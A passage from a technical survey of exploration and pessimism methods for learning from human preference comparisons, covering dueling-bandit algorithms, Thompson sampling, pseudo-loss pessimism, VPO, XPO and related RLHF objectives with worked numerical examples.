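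Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, draws both responses independently from a distribution p. This distribution must satisfy, for every response i,

p(i) ≥ 2 / ( 5K + γ · ℓ(i) ),

where ℓ(i) is the predicted margin by which i loses to a response drawn from p, and the denominator must be positive. The rule resembles inverse-gap weighting, except that it compares each response with the learner's own distribution instead of with the leader. A response may be rare only if it clearly loses. Because p appears on both sides, the learner finds it by solving a convex problem with K variables.

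Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that a suitable p always exists when γ is at least 2K. Their proof uses the fact that the contest is symmetric, so if the learner could see the opponent's distribution before choosing its own, it could copy it and tie. By the minimax theorem, the learner can do nearly as well when it has to choose first.

For large enough T, the best-response regret is at most √(5 · K · T · Reg_Sq(T)). In each round, the algorithm requests K(K − 1)/2 predictions and does additional computation polynomial in K. For a single prompt and an arbitrary table of preferences with no assumed structure, however, the class is so large that the bound becomes √(K³T), a factor of K above the optimum.

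In the three-response example with γ = 200, probabilities of about 2%, 7% and 91% for A, B and C satisfy the condition. But both draws are then C in about 82% of rounds, and comparing C with itself provides no information.

### Replacing the online oracle with an offline one

An online oracle must keep its error small on any sequence of examples, whereas an offline oracle only needs to predict well on average over the distribution from which its batch was independently drawn. In *Taming the Monster Every Context*, Qin and Zhang (2026) consider the offline assumption milder because statistical learning theory provides guarantees for many more function classes in the offline case, and because offline oracles are simpler to implement. Training a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons is an offline fit.

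When Foster and Rakhlin published SquareCB, they left open whether an offline oracle could achieve the same regret. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) showed that it could, with regret of order √(KT log|F|) and only occasional refits. The learner keeps the fitted model fixed for a block of rounds and draws every response in the block by the same rule, so the examples are independent and the offline guarantee applies. This argument requires prompts drawn independently from one distribution, whereas SquareCB works for any sequence of prompts.

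An offline fit is accurate only where the previous block collected data, so the learner must also keep its data broad. Qin and Zhang turn this requirement into a general rule. Their learner picks the distribution p that minimizes, over the worst competing distribution q,

( predicted reward of q − predicted reward of p ) + (1/γ) · coverage(p, q).

The coverage term is the squared width D² from the previous section, with the average reward of q instead of a single response's reward, and data from p instead of the reference policy. For K unrelated responses, the coverage of response a is at most 1/p(a). Substituting this bound into the rule and balancing the terms gives inverse-gap weighting with a slightly different normalization. For a general class, the coverage term is as hard to compute as any other width, so in classes whose structure allows it, Qin and Zhang replace the term with upper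 bounds that are easier to compute.

Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, use offline oracles to learn from comparisons and choose each pair by solving a regularized min-max problem. A version of the paper titled *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits* gives a best-response regret of order K√T for K responses and √(dT) for continuous decision spaces, where d is a measure of the problem's dimension. In their conference slides, Saha and Schapire state that the results hold "for special classes", so the rates may not extend to every class with an offline oracle. The rate for K responses is hard to compare with Saha and Krishnamurthy's because theirs includes the oracle's error as a separate factor.

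### Too many responses

All the rates for K responses grow with K. This seems to make them useless for text, because even the square root of the 10^470 possible responses mentioned earlier is 10^235. The running time is equally impractical, because the learner needs a prediction for every response or every pair of responses.

No action-selection rule that works with every regression oracle can remove the dependence on the number of possible responses. Foster and Rakhlin consider an example with K unrelated actions and a single context. An online regression oracle can keep its total excess error down to log K, but any bandit algorithm must incur regret on the order of √(KT) over T rounds, because finding the one good action among many unrelated ones requires trying a large share of them. A reduction that works with every oracle must therefore have a factor of about √K in its regret bound.

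Only structure that links responses to one another can replace K. If the reward is linear in d known features of the response, with weights that may vary by prompt, the best rates with an online oracle grow as √(dT log|F|). Qin and Zhang obtain near-optimal regret with an offline oracle in this setting, including when a known link function transforms the linear score. The requirement that the features be known is hard to meet in practice, because a reward model for text typically computes its score linearly from the last layer of a neural network, and that layer is learned from the data.

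*Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (Zhu and Mineiro, 2022) uses a weaker benchmark instead. It compares the learner with distributions that make no action more than 1/h times as likely as a fixed base distribution does, rather than with the best single action. This replaces K with 1/h in the regret, so with h = 0.01 the factor √K becomes 10. If the base distribution is the reference language model, the condition on these distributions is a coverage bound with ratio 1/h.

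This makes the benchmark weaker. If the reference model produces the best response with probability 10^(−30), the benchmark policy may produce it with probability at most 10^(−28), so the learner can nearly match the benchmark without finding that response. The approach suits problems in which the reference model already writes good responses sometimes. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023), a dissertation that includes this work, reports strong results for linear structure and smoothed benchmarks on datasets with up to millions of actions. Those experiments use numerical feedback and actions from fixed lists or continuous ranges, so they don't show how well the approach works for free text.

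### Adding noise to the reward model

Randomizing the model avoids the explicit factor K. The learner draws a noisy reward function and then needs only the best policy for that function, which a policy-optimization oracle computes. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) uses this idea in two algorithms with very different computational requirements.

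PR-LSVI is an efficient algorithm for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. Each round has five steps.

1. Fit the reward parameters to the comparisons with a likelihood oracle, which gives θ̂.
2. Draw θ from a normal distribution centered on θ̂ with covariance σ²Σ⁻¹. The matrix Σ adds up the outer products of the feature differences between compared trajectories, plus a multiple of the identity.
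3. Work backward from the last time step, estimating future rewards by least squares and adding normal noise to these estimates as well.
4. Follow the policy that is best under the noisy estimates, and record one trajectory from it and one from the previous round's policy.
5. Ask people to compare the two trajectories only if two random draws of the reward model would disagree about them by more than a threshold ε on average.

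Adding noise to the fitted reward parameter θ avoids a computational problem with optimistic bonuses. Such a bonus depends on the features of a whole trajectory through a square root, so it does not split into a sum of per-step bonuses. Dynamic programming, the standard method for finding a best policy, requires such a sum. A noisy θ still assigns a reward to every step, so dynamic programming works. The learner also doesn't need to be optimistic in every round. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation about 16% of the time, and well-scaled noise makes the learner optimistic often enough to drive exploration.

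Up to logarithmic factors and a lower-order term, the regret over T rounds is

ε · T · √d + d³ · H^(5/2) · √(κ + B²) · √T,

where B limits the size of the reward parameters and κ is again the inverse of the link function's smallest slope. The number of questions is at most of order d⁴ (κ + B²)² / ε². A threshold of T^(−1/2) gives a regret that grows as √T but may require a question in every round. With T^(−1/4), the regret grows as T^(3/4) and the number of questions as √T. A known lower bound rules out a better trade-off in terms of T.

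With the Bradley-Terry model and a finite set of actions, every step of PR-LSVI takes polynomial time. Wu and Sun describe it as the first efficient algorithm with sublinear worst-case regret from preferences, even for environments with few enough states to list in a table. However, its regret bound contains large powers of d, the number of features. With 1,000 features, the bound improves on the trivial one only after more than 10^18 rounds, ignoring constants.

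Step 4 also avoids the wasted comparisons of MinMaxDB. As a policy becomes more deterministic, its trajectories become more alike, but a comparison with an older policy can still be informative.

Unlike inverse-gap weighting, adding noise to the model makes the choice probabilities depend on the amount of evidence. The next table shows the probability of choosing C in the three-response example as C's record against A varies and B's stays at 70 of 100. The last column uses a normal approximation to the likelihood.

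| Record of C against A | Inverse-gap weighting, γ = 200 | Best response under a noisy draw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 90% | 58% |
| 300 of 400 | 90% | 85% |
| 2 of 4 | 2% | 20% |

C has won 2 of 4 comparisons, so it looks worse than B but may well be better. The learner keeps testing C when it uses the noisy model, but tests it a tenth as often with inverse-gap weighting. In SquareCB, the amount of data matters only through the oracle's predictions and the choice of γ.

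### Thompson sampling for general classes

Wu and Sun's other algorithm, PbTS, drops the linear structure. It uses Thompson sampling, a method that starts with a prior distribution over possible models and updates it as data arrive. The updated distribution, or posterior, gives each reward function r a weight proportional to

prior(r) × (probability of the observed comparisons under r).

Each round, PbTS draws one reward function and one model of the environment from their posteriors and follows the best policy for that pair. As before, it compares the result with the previous round's policy and asks people only when two posterior draws disagree enough. This test is easier than the width test in P2R from the previous section because the learner can estimate the average disagreement from a moderate number of draws.

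The guarantee for PbTS bounds Bayesian regret, the average loss over problems drawn from the prior. For small enough ε, the bound grows as √T, multiplied by a version of the eluder dimension for both the reward class and the class of environment models. This is weaker than the worst-case guarantee for PR-LSVI, because the regret could be large on a problem with low prior probability. The bound does not depend explicitly on K, but it relies more on the structure of the reward class, and it needs both classes to have a small eluder dimension. Foster and Rakhlin note that Thompson sampling, like optimism, can have regret proportional to |F| on general classes.

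*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) analyzes a variant that keeps a posterior over action-value functions instead of full models of the environment. An action-value function predicts the total future reward of an action, so subtracting the expected value of the next state recovers the reward of the current step. From these rewards, the learner can compute how probable the comparisons are under each candidate function.

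Their Bayesian regret also grows as √T. The other factors are the horizon, the size of the class and its Bellman eluder dimension, which applies the idea of the eluder dimension to violations of the Bellman equation linking present and future values. The class must contain the true value function. It must also be closed under one step of the backward calculation, a condition called completeness.

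Feng and Fu's main analysis treats the transition probabilities as known. When these are unknown, they propose estimating them from transition counts, which is practical only if the same states recur. For text, assuming known transitions is harmless because adding a token to a response always produces the same longer response. The completeness assumption is much harder to defend for a neural network. Their contribution is statistical and does not reduce the computation needed to draw from the posterior.

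### Posterior samples and ensembles

None of the standard oracles samples from a posterior. A sample depends on how probability is spread over the whole class, not only on the best fit. Wu and Sun call the required subroutines Bayesian supervised learning oracles and identify the posterior as the computational bottleneck of PbTS. For linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model with a normal prior, established methods can sample from the posterior in polynomial time. For neural networks, assuming an exact posterior sampler is considerably stronger than assuming that training finds a good fit.

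The usual substitute for confidence bounds is an ensemble of reward models, each trained on a randomly resampled (bootstrapped) copy of the data. The learner acts on one model chosen at random. Training each model takes one call to a likelihood oracle. According to Foster and Rakhlin, such methods lack strong guarantees except in special cases. Even so, a bootstrap method sometimes beat RegCB in experiments by Foster and colleagues.

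With plenty of data, an ensemble reproduces roughly the right spread. Resampling B's 100 comparisons varies its fitted reward by about 0.22, close to the standard deviation of the normal approximation. The method can fail when there are few comparisons, as with C's four, because about 32% of the resampled copies contain no loss and the likelihood fit then has no finite value.

Exploration would suffer more in the opposite case, where C had lost all four comparisons. Every copy would contain four losses, so all the members would rank C last and the learner would never try it again. A posterior with a reasonable prior would still give C some chance. PR-LSVI also avoids this problem, because the identity term in Σ keeps the noise wide wherever data are scarce. Adding a few random artificial comparisons to each copy would restore some variation in an ensemble, but the choice of comparisons then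 acts as a prior, and a poor one can keep the learner from trying a good response.

### No pessimism for fixed data

Randomization works for exploration because later data correct its mistakes. The learner can underrate the best response in most rounds, as long as an occasional high draw leads it to test that response. With fixed data, the learner commits to one policy and gets no correction. In the three-response example, a learner using noisy draws picks C 58% of the time based on four comparisons, while a pessimistic learner picks B. Inverse-gap weighting with γ = 200 puts even more probability on C and the rest on responses that look worse, which is useless if the learner cannot use the results.

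A learner can imitate pessimism with an ensemble by judging each policy by the lowest value that any member gives it. The ensemble then serves as a rough confidence set, but it is safe only to the extent that its members vary. If the reward is linear in d features and the ensemble has fewer than d members, every member agrees with the central fit along at least one direction in feature space. A policy trained to maximize this lowest value can move in that direction without any penalty for uncertainty, even if the data contain little information about it.

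## Putting optimism or pessimism into a single modified fit

A learner with fixed data can also build pessimism into the fit itself by changing the objective so that the single function or policy it produces is already cautious. It then needs no confidence set, width or ensemble. A learner that can collect more data can reverse the sign of the change to get optimism. Both approaches assume that the training routine can solve the altered problem, and this assumption is much safer for pessimism than for optimism.

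### Pessimism from one classifier call

The cleanest version changes only the data and leaves the training routine alone. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, study contextual bandits with a fixed log. Each record contains a context xᵢ, an action aᵢ, its loss ℓᵢ between 0 and 1, and the probability μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) with which the logging policy chose that action. The usual estimate of a policy's loss is

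R̂(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, but an action that the logging policy rarely tried may have few recorded losses or none, and then it looks nearly free. Wang and colleagues therefore add a pseudo-loss, which charges every action for being rare in the log:

R̂(π) + β_PL · (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) / μ(a | xᵢ).

The weight β_PL (written β in their paper) is unrelated to the KL strength. Both terms are linear in the policy's probabilities, so minimizing their sum is a cost-sensitive classification problem. A cost-sensitive classifier takes a cost for every action in every context and returns the policy with the smallest total cost. The learner sets the cost of each action a in context xᵢ to β_PL/μ(a | xᵢ), adds ℓᵢ/μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) to the cost of the recorded action aᵢ, and calls the classifier once.

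In the three-response example, every comparison includes A, so we can count a defeat by A as a loss of 1. The estimated losses are 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C. The penalty adds β_PL times each response's coverage ratio, which is 1.04 for B and 26 for C. The learner therefore chooses B whenever β_PL is above about 0.002.

For a finite class Π and a well-chosen weight, the returned policy's loss exceeds that of any policy π in the class by at most a constant times

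√( p_max · PL(π) · log(|Π|/δ) / N ),

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N. Here PL(π) is the expected pseudo-loss of π, and p_max is the highest probability that any policy in the class gives an action. The leading term depends on the coverage of π alone, although the 1/N term still contains the worst coverage ratio in the class. The result requires no realizability assumption.

An older method, empirical-Bernstein pessimism, has a tighter guarantee. It penalizes each policy by the standard error of its estimated loss, so its bound contains the variance of that estimate instead of p_max · PL(π). The variance is never larger and can be much smaller. For example, if π is the logging policy, the variance is at most 1/4, while PL(π) equals the number of actions. But a standard error is not a sum of separate terms for each record, so a classifier cannot minimize it.

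Wang and colleagues' experiments reflect this tradeoff. On four public classification datasets, they varied the amount of data, the type of loss, the number of actions and the logging policy. They count 24 environments per dataset, although the options they list multiply to 36. The pseudo-loss beat the same learner without pessimism in 99.5% of conditions, with a median improvement of 11.7%. Empirical-Bernstein pessimism improved on the baseline by a median of 19.1% where it could be used, but it ran about ten times slower and didn't work with one of the two optimizers. With each penalty in its best configuration, the pseudo-loss won in 26% of settings. All the policies used linear models, so the results don't show how the method behaves with neural networks.

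The reduction does not apply directly to human preferences. It needs an absolute loss for each action, which a comparison between two freely varying responses does not provide, and it needs known logging probabilities. One can compute these for a language model, but they are tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has 1/μ ≈ 10^30, so the penalty for rarity would far exceed any difference in quality.

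### Adding the best achievable value to the likelihood

For comparisons, researchers change the likelihood fit instead. Let J⋆(r) be the highest KL-regularized value that any policy can reach if r is the true reward. The modified fit maximizes

L(r) + α · J⋆(r) for optimism, or L(r) − α · J⋆(r) for pessimism.

Among reward functions that explain the data about equally well, an optimistic fit selects one under which the best policy achieves a high value, while a pessimistic fit selects one under which even the best policy achieves little. Biasing a likelihood fit toward high value goes back to Kumar and Becker in 1982.

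The next table applies both versions to the three-response example, with A's reward fixed at zero, a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

| Fit | Reward of B | Reward of C | Probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 | 1.10 | 16%, 37%, 47% |
| Optimistic, α = 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.12 | 9%, 20%, 71% |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 19%, 43%, 38% |
| Pessimistic, α = 10 | 0.60 | −0.62 | 30%, 54%, 16% |

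The extra term contains no measure of uncertainty, yet it moves C's reward much more than B's. It pulls on each response's reward in proportion to the probability that the best policy gives that response. B's reward moves less because it is fitted to 100 comparisons, while C's is fitted to only four.

Once α reaches 1, the optimistic fit in this example raises C's reward without limit. C has lost only one comparison, so raising its reward by one unit lowers the log-likelihood by at most one unit, while the bonus grows by almost α. The theory therefore assumes bounded rewards, and the exact optimistic fit then puts C at the upper bound.

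Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, prove that such a fit can replace a search over a confidence set. Their algorithm, MEX, handles ordinary reinforcement learning with observed rewards. Before each of T episodes, it chooses the hypothesis f (a model of the environment or a value function) that maximizes α · V_f minus the error of f on past data, where V_f is the best value achievable if f is true. It then follows the best policy for f. MEX makes one modified fit per episode and keeps α fixed throughout. (Liu and colleagues put the weight on the error instead, as η = 1/α.)

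The proof has three steps.

1. The chosen f scores at least as well as the true hypothesis f⋆. The true best value can therefore exceed V_f by at most (error of f⋆ − error of f)/α.
2. With high probability, the difference in brackets is at most Λ − E. Here Λ grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and E measures how wrong f is, in expectation, on data like those already collected.
3. The remaining loss is the amount by which V_f exceeds what the policy really earns. Added over all episodes, this is at most (sum of all E)/α + αd/4 plus smaller terms. The generalized eluder coefficient d measures how badly a hypothesis can fail on new data after fitting old data well.

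The terms in E cancel, leaving TΛ/α + αd/4. Setting α proportional to √(TΛ/d) gives regret of order √(dΛT). A single fixed weight is enough because a hypothesis can be too optimistic in one episode only if the data it produces count against it later.

Liu and colleagues describe MEX as requiring only a maximization, which is true when f is a model of the environment but not when f is a value function. In the latter case, the error term subtracts the smallest error that any function could achieve on the same targets, and computing that smallest error requires a second fit inside the first. In simulated robotics tasks with sparse rewards, practical versions of MEX outperformed the standard methods they build on.

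### Training the policy directly

For language models, computing J⋆(r) seems to require a policy-optimization oracle inside the reward fit. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, remove this inner step. Their method, VPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO relies on the closed form for the best KL-regularized policy, which we can solve for the reward:

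r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The normalizing constant Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the likelihood, and the learner can maximize the likelihood over policies.

If we substitute the same formula into the KL-regularized value, everything except β · log Z(x) cancels, so J⋆(r) is the average of β · log Z(x) over prompts. This is still an intractable sum for text. But comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so Cen and colleagues are free to fix that constant. They require the average reward under a chosen calibration policy π_cal to be zero. Averaging the formula for r over π_cal then gives

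J⋆(r) = −β · E_cal[ log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

which a learner can estimate from samples of π_cal. Optimistic VPO therefore minimizes the DPO loss plus αβ · E_cal[ log π(y | x) ], and pessimistic VPO subtracts the same term. Optimism pushes the policy away from the calibration responses, and pessimism pulls it toward them. In the table above, A is the only calibration response. Its probability falls from 16% to 9% under optimism and rises to 19% or 30% under pessimism.

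With fixed data, VPO needs one modified fit. Online, it needs one per round, and each round compares two responses drawn from the current policy. Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for linear rewards with d features, assuming an exact solution of each fit. The online regret over T rounds is at most of order

exp( 2C + C/β ) · √( c_cal · d · T ),

up to logarithmic factors, where C bounds the size of the reward parameters and c_cal is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. The exponential factor is a serious weakness. At C = 1 and β = 0.1, it is about 160,000. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best values of β reported for InstructGPT were about 0.01 to 0.02, and at β = 0.02 the factor exceeds 10^22.

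The offline bound shrinks as 1/√N when α is set to √N (about 10 in the example, as in the last row of the table). Its main term measures how well the data cover the optimal policy, but its constants also include √( vᵀ (Σ + I/N)⁻¹ v ). Here v is the difference in average features between the learned policy and π_cal, which is unknown before training, and Σ is computed from the compared pairs as in Zhu and colleagues' penalty. If the data don't cover a direction in which the two policies differ, this square root can grow as √N. Because the bound contains its square, the bound then no longer guarantees anything. FREEHAND's guarantee is stronger because it depends only on how well the data cover the target policy.

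In experiments with fixed data, Cen and colleagues trained three language models on multiple-choice science questions, pairing each correct answer with the incorrect ones. They report that pessimistic VPO performed consistently well against DPO and a related method and avoided over-optimization. Each question has only a handful of possible answers, so this test is closer to the three-response example than to free text.

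*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) starts instead from a max-min problem. The learner seeks the policy that maximizes

min over r of { α · ( J_β(π; r) − E_base[ r ] ) − L(r) },

where E_base averages over a baseline policy. This is FREEHAND with a KL penalty and with the constraint on the likelihood turned into a penalty, a change that Zhan and colleagues suggested without proof.

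We can see why an exact solution keeps FREEHAND's rate. Let r̃ be the reward function that attains the minimum for the target policy. Because the learned policy has the best minimum, its true loss relative to the target is at most

( error of r̃ about the target's margin ) + ( L(r̃) − L(r⋆) ) / α.

If r̃ errs by e on pairs like those in the data, the first term is at most C_r · e, where C_r is FREEHAND's coverage coefficient. This error lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to N · e²/κ², so the second term is strongly negative when e is large. With α proportional to √N, the sum is at most of order C_r · κ · √( log(𝒩/δ) / N ) for every e.

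The max-min form still requires an inner search for every policy. To replace it with a single fit, the learner has to reverse the order, first choosing the reward function that minimizes α · ( J⋆(r) − E_base[ r ] ) − L(r) and then taking the best policy for that reward function. Substituting the closed form turns this objective into the DPO loss minus αβ · E_base[ log π(y | x) ]. The added term is the loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. This is pessimistic VPO with the baseline policy as π_cal, and it needs one training run.

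Reversing the order is safe when the class of reward functions is convex. Cen and colleagues prove for VPO that the fitted reward and its best policy then form a saddle point, so neither can be improved while the other is held fixed. Without convexity, the result can be far from pessimistic. Suppose only two reward functions fit the data equally well, and no others fit it. One gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of −1, and the other does the opposite. With a weak KL penalty, a single fit returns one of these functions and a policy that nearly always gives the response it favors, so the policy's worst-case expected reward is close to −1. The max-min solution mixes B and C equally and guarantees an expected reward of 0.

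The online counterpart is XPO, from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024). It adds a multiple of E_ref[ log π(y | x) ] to the DPO loss, which corresponds to optimistic VPO with the reference policy as π_cal. Each round requires one modified fit and one comparison between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The paper claims that XPO is the first practical online RLHF method whose sample efficiency holds for general function classes, whereas VPO's theorems cover only linear rewards. The paper also shows that online DPO without a bonus can need exponentially many comparisons.

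XPO's guarantee extends to sequences of actions if the environment is deterministic. The reward for each token equals a term in log π plus the value of the current state minus the value of the next one. When we add up the rewards over a whole response, these values cancel in pairs, but only if each action leads to a known next state, as it does in text generation. According to Li and Yan, XPO's regret grows as √T but, like VPO's, depends exponentially on parameters such as the ratio of the reward range to β.

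### Why optimism is harder to compute than pessimism

Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The negative log-likelihood −L is then a convex function of θ, so an optimizer can find its minimum reliably. The best value is

J⋆(θ) = β · E_x[ log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) / β ) ].

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex. Here the matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of φ(x, y) within each prompt under the best policy, averaged over prompts and divided by β, so it has no negative eigenvalues. Convexity does not require the KL penalty, because for any set of policies J⋆ is a maximum of functions that are linear in the reward, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

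The pessimistic fit minimizes −L + αJ⋆, which is convex because both terms are. The optimistic fit minimizes −L − αJ⋆, a difference of convex functions, which can have many local minima. It stays convex only where the curvature of the likelihood exceeds α times the curvature of J⋆. This requires data that are informative in every direction in which the best policy's responses vary, and exploration is least necessary where the data are already informative. In the three-response example, the likelihood has a curvature of about 0.84 in C's reward when B and C have equal rewards. With α = 0.8, the bonus's curvature at that point is about 0.2 for β = 1, less than the likelihood's, but 2 for β = 0.1, which is more.

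Gradient descent on the optimistic objective can get stuck in a local minimum where the learner doesn't explore. Let C win 2 of its 4 comparisons, and let β = 0.1 and α = 1.9. The exact optimistic fit gives C a reward of 3.66, well above B's, so the learner tests C. Gradient steps that start from the plain fit leave C's reward near zero. The best policy at that point almost never chooses C, so the bonus has almost no gradient with respect to C's reward, and the steps never reach the higher reward that would improve the objective.

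The MEX proof only requires the returned function to score at least as well as the true one, but a learner that has found a local optimum can't check whether it does. An exact optimistic fit is therefore a strong assumption even for linear rewards, where the plain and pessimistic fits are both routine.

For neural networks, even the plain fit is non-convex, so neither optimism nor pessimism has a computational guarantee. The pessimistic loss penalizes low probabilities for the calibration responses, while the optimistic loss rewards them. Most responses sampled from a reference model appear in no comparison that would offset this reward, so a flexible enough policy can lower the optimistic loss without limit by driving their probabilities to zero. Engineers avoid this by giving the optimistic term a small weight and keeping training runs short, so they do not solve the optimization problem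 that the theory assumes they solve.

### Comparisons that leave the important question open

Li and Yan show that even an exact optimistic fit can lead to poor exploration. VPO's bonus favors responses whose advantage over the calibration policy is uncertain. But VPO draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy, so the preference labels measure how these responses compare with each other, not with the calibration policy.

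Their first example has three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a calibration policy that puts most of its weight on the best response. With probability 4/9, the first comparison does not include the best response, so the data contain no information about how it compares with the others. The optimistic fit can then raise the bonus by giving the best response the lowest possible reward and one of the others the highest. The next policy chooses the best response with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)), where r_max is the upper limit on rewards, and the learner keeps comparing the two bad responses with each other.

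Li and Yan prove that, for any α > 0 and r_max/β ≥ 3, there is a probability of at least 0.16 that VPO loses at least 1/2 in every round from the second up to round exp(r_max/β)/2. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. This is consistent with VPO's √T regret bound, which has an exponential factor large enough to cover the loss in these rounds. It also means that a better analysis could not remove the exponential dependence without a change to VPO itself.

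XPO and a similar algorithm called SELM draw one of the two responses from the reference policy. This fixes the mismatch but can waste comparisons in another way. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference policy almost always gives a poor response. Two rare responses are much better, and one has a reward 2 higher than the other. Each good response beats the poor one nearly every time, so the learner cannot tell which good response is better. With probability at least 1/64, the loss is at least 0.01 per round for min(M, exp(r_max)/2) rounds, where each good response has probability 1/M under the reference policy. This bound is less worrying than the first, since it covers at most 74 rounds for r_max = 5.

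Their remedy is to let the calibration policy move. In each round, the learner uses its current policy for calibration, computes the next policy with the optimistic fit, and compares one response from each. This resembles PR-LSVI, which also compares successive policies. The regret grows as

T^( (β+1)/(β+2) ),

with factors polynomial in the number of responses and the reward range, and a further factor M^β for a reference policy that disagrees with human preferences. The exponent is 2/3 at β = 1 and approaches 1/2 as β goes to zero. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown in T is unavoidable without exponential factors. They prove the result only for a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and a polynomial in the number of responses is no help for free text. Their algorithm also still assumes an exact optimistic fit in every round.

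### A bonus that cancels

Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that adding the bonus α · J⋆(r) to the likelihood leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged. By the closed form for r, every reward function is the sum of a policy part, β · log(π/π_ref), and a constant for each prompt, β · log Z(x). The likelihood depends only on the policy part and J⋆ depends only on the constants, so the fit can increase the bonus arbitrarily without changing the policy.

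The lemma does not apply to VPO as Cen and colleagues define it, because the calibration condition ties each constant to the policy. In the three-response example, where A's reward is fixed at zero, the optimistic fit changes the policy. Li and colleagues accept that the implemented versions of VPO, XPO and SELM differ from the version in their lemma and can work. Their result mainly shows that, under the KL penalty, the exploratory effect comes entirely from the calibration step. They also show that for other divergences, such as forward KL, the uncalibrated bonus pulls the policy toward the reference model.

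They propose a general exploratory bonus that rewards the policy for giving low probability to responses from the reference model. One version subtracts the average of π(y | x) over these responses, and another uses the average of 1/π(y | x). XPO's term, −log π(y | x), is also a special case. To count as optimistic under their criterion, the bonus must give a stronger incentive for responses that past policies rarely produced. In practice, they use the reference model in place of those past policies. The bonus therefore measures novelty rather than uncertainty, since a response that is rare under the reference model still attracts the bonus after people have judged it many times.

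Li and colleagues trained two models for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human judges. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat the original model's.

| Method, with KL penalty | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO without a bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| General exploratory bonus, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

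The older bonuses scored within 1.5 points of plain online DPO, sometimes below it, and the new ones scored about 1 to 3 points above it. Differences were larger on mathematics problems that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, had failed to solve in two attempts. After training on about 12,000 of these, the model solved an average of 62% to 63% of the problems in three benchmarks within 16 attempts, compared with 57% for DPO. Exploration should matter most on such problems, because good responses to them are rare. Performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main loss, and larger bonuses hurt it. Bonuses in this range change training only slightly, so the method used in practice is far from the exact optimistic fits in the theorems.

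Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, respond by putting an explicit measure of uncertainty back into the objective. They argue that limited data make it hard to estimate bonuses defined as averages over the current policy's responses, so the policy can abandon a promising region too early. Their bonus is the average of

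σ( β · m_π(x; y, y′) + b(x, y, y′) ),

where β · m_π is the reward difference implied by the policy. The radius b is a scale factor times the width that Zhu and colleagues use for linear rewards, here computed for a pair of responses with features from the last layer of a frozen language model.

Because b doesn't depend on the policy, it affects training only through the slope of σ, which is steepest at zero. For a response the policy has already made unlikely, a moderate radius moves the argument of σ toward zero and strengthens the update that makes the response more likely again. The theoretical scale factor for b assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and it grows exponentially with the size of the reward parameters. In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a constant divided by the typical width in past data, so the radius still ranks comparisons by uncertainty but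 no longer bounds the error.

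## Alternating pessimistic reward fits with policy updates

A single modified fit can fail when two reward functions explain the data equally well, one favoring B and the other C, because it selects only one of them. A learner can avoid this by treating the max-min problem as a repeated game. In each round, one routine finds a reward function unfavorable to the current policy, and another improves the policy under that reward function. After the last round, the learner returns the average of all the policies it has tried.

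The approach comes from offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. Jiang and Xie present a standard version, PSPI, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021.

1. Start with a policy π₁ that chooses every action with equal probability.
2. In round t, call an oracle that returns f_t, the value function that gives π_t the lowest value among all those consistent with the data. A value function counts as consistent if its estimated violation of the Bellman equation stays below a threshold.
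3. Set π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp( η · f_t(s, a) ), where η is a small step size.
4. After T rounds, return the uniform mixture of π₁, …, π_T.

The update in step 3 is the closed-form solution of the KL-regularized problem, with the current policy as the reference and 1/η as the KL strength. To use the mixture, the learner draws one of the T policies at the start of a trajectory and follows it to the end, so the mixture's expected reward is the average of the T policies' expected rewards.

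### Why the average policy is good enough

Let m(π; r) be the margin of a policy π over the reference under a reward function r, and let r_t be the worst reward function in the confidence set for π_t. Suppose the policy updates have low regret, meaning that for any fixed target policy π,

average over t of [ m(π; r_t) − m(π_t; r_t) ] ≤ ρ,

where ρ shrinks as T grows. Then the mixture π̄ satisfies, for every r in the confidence set,

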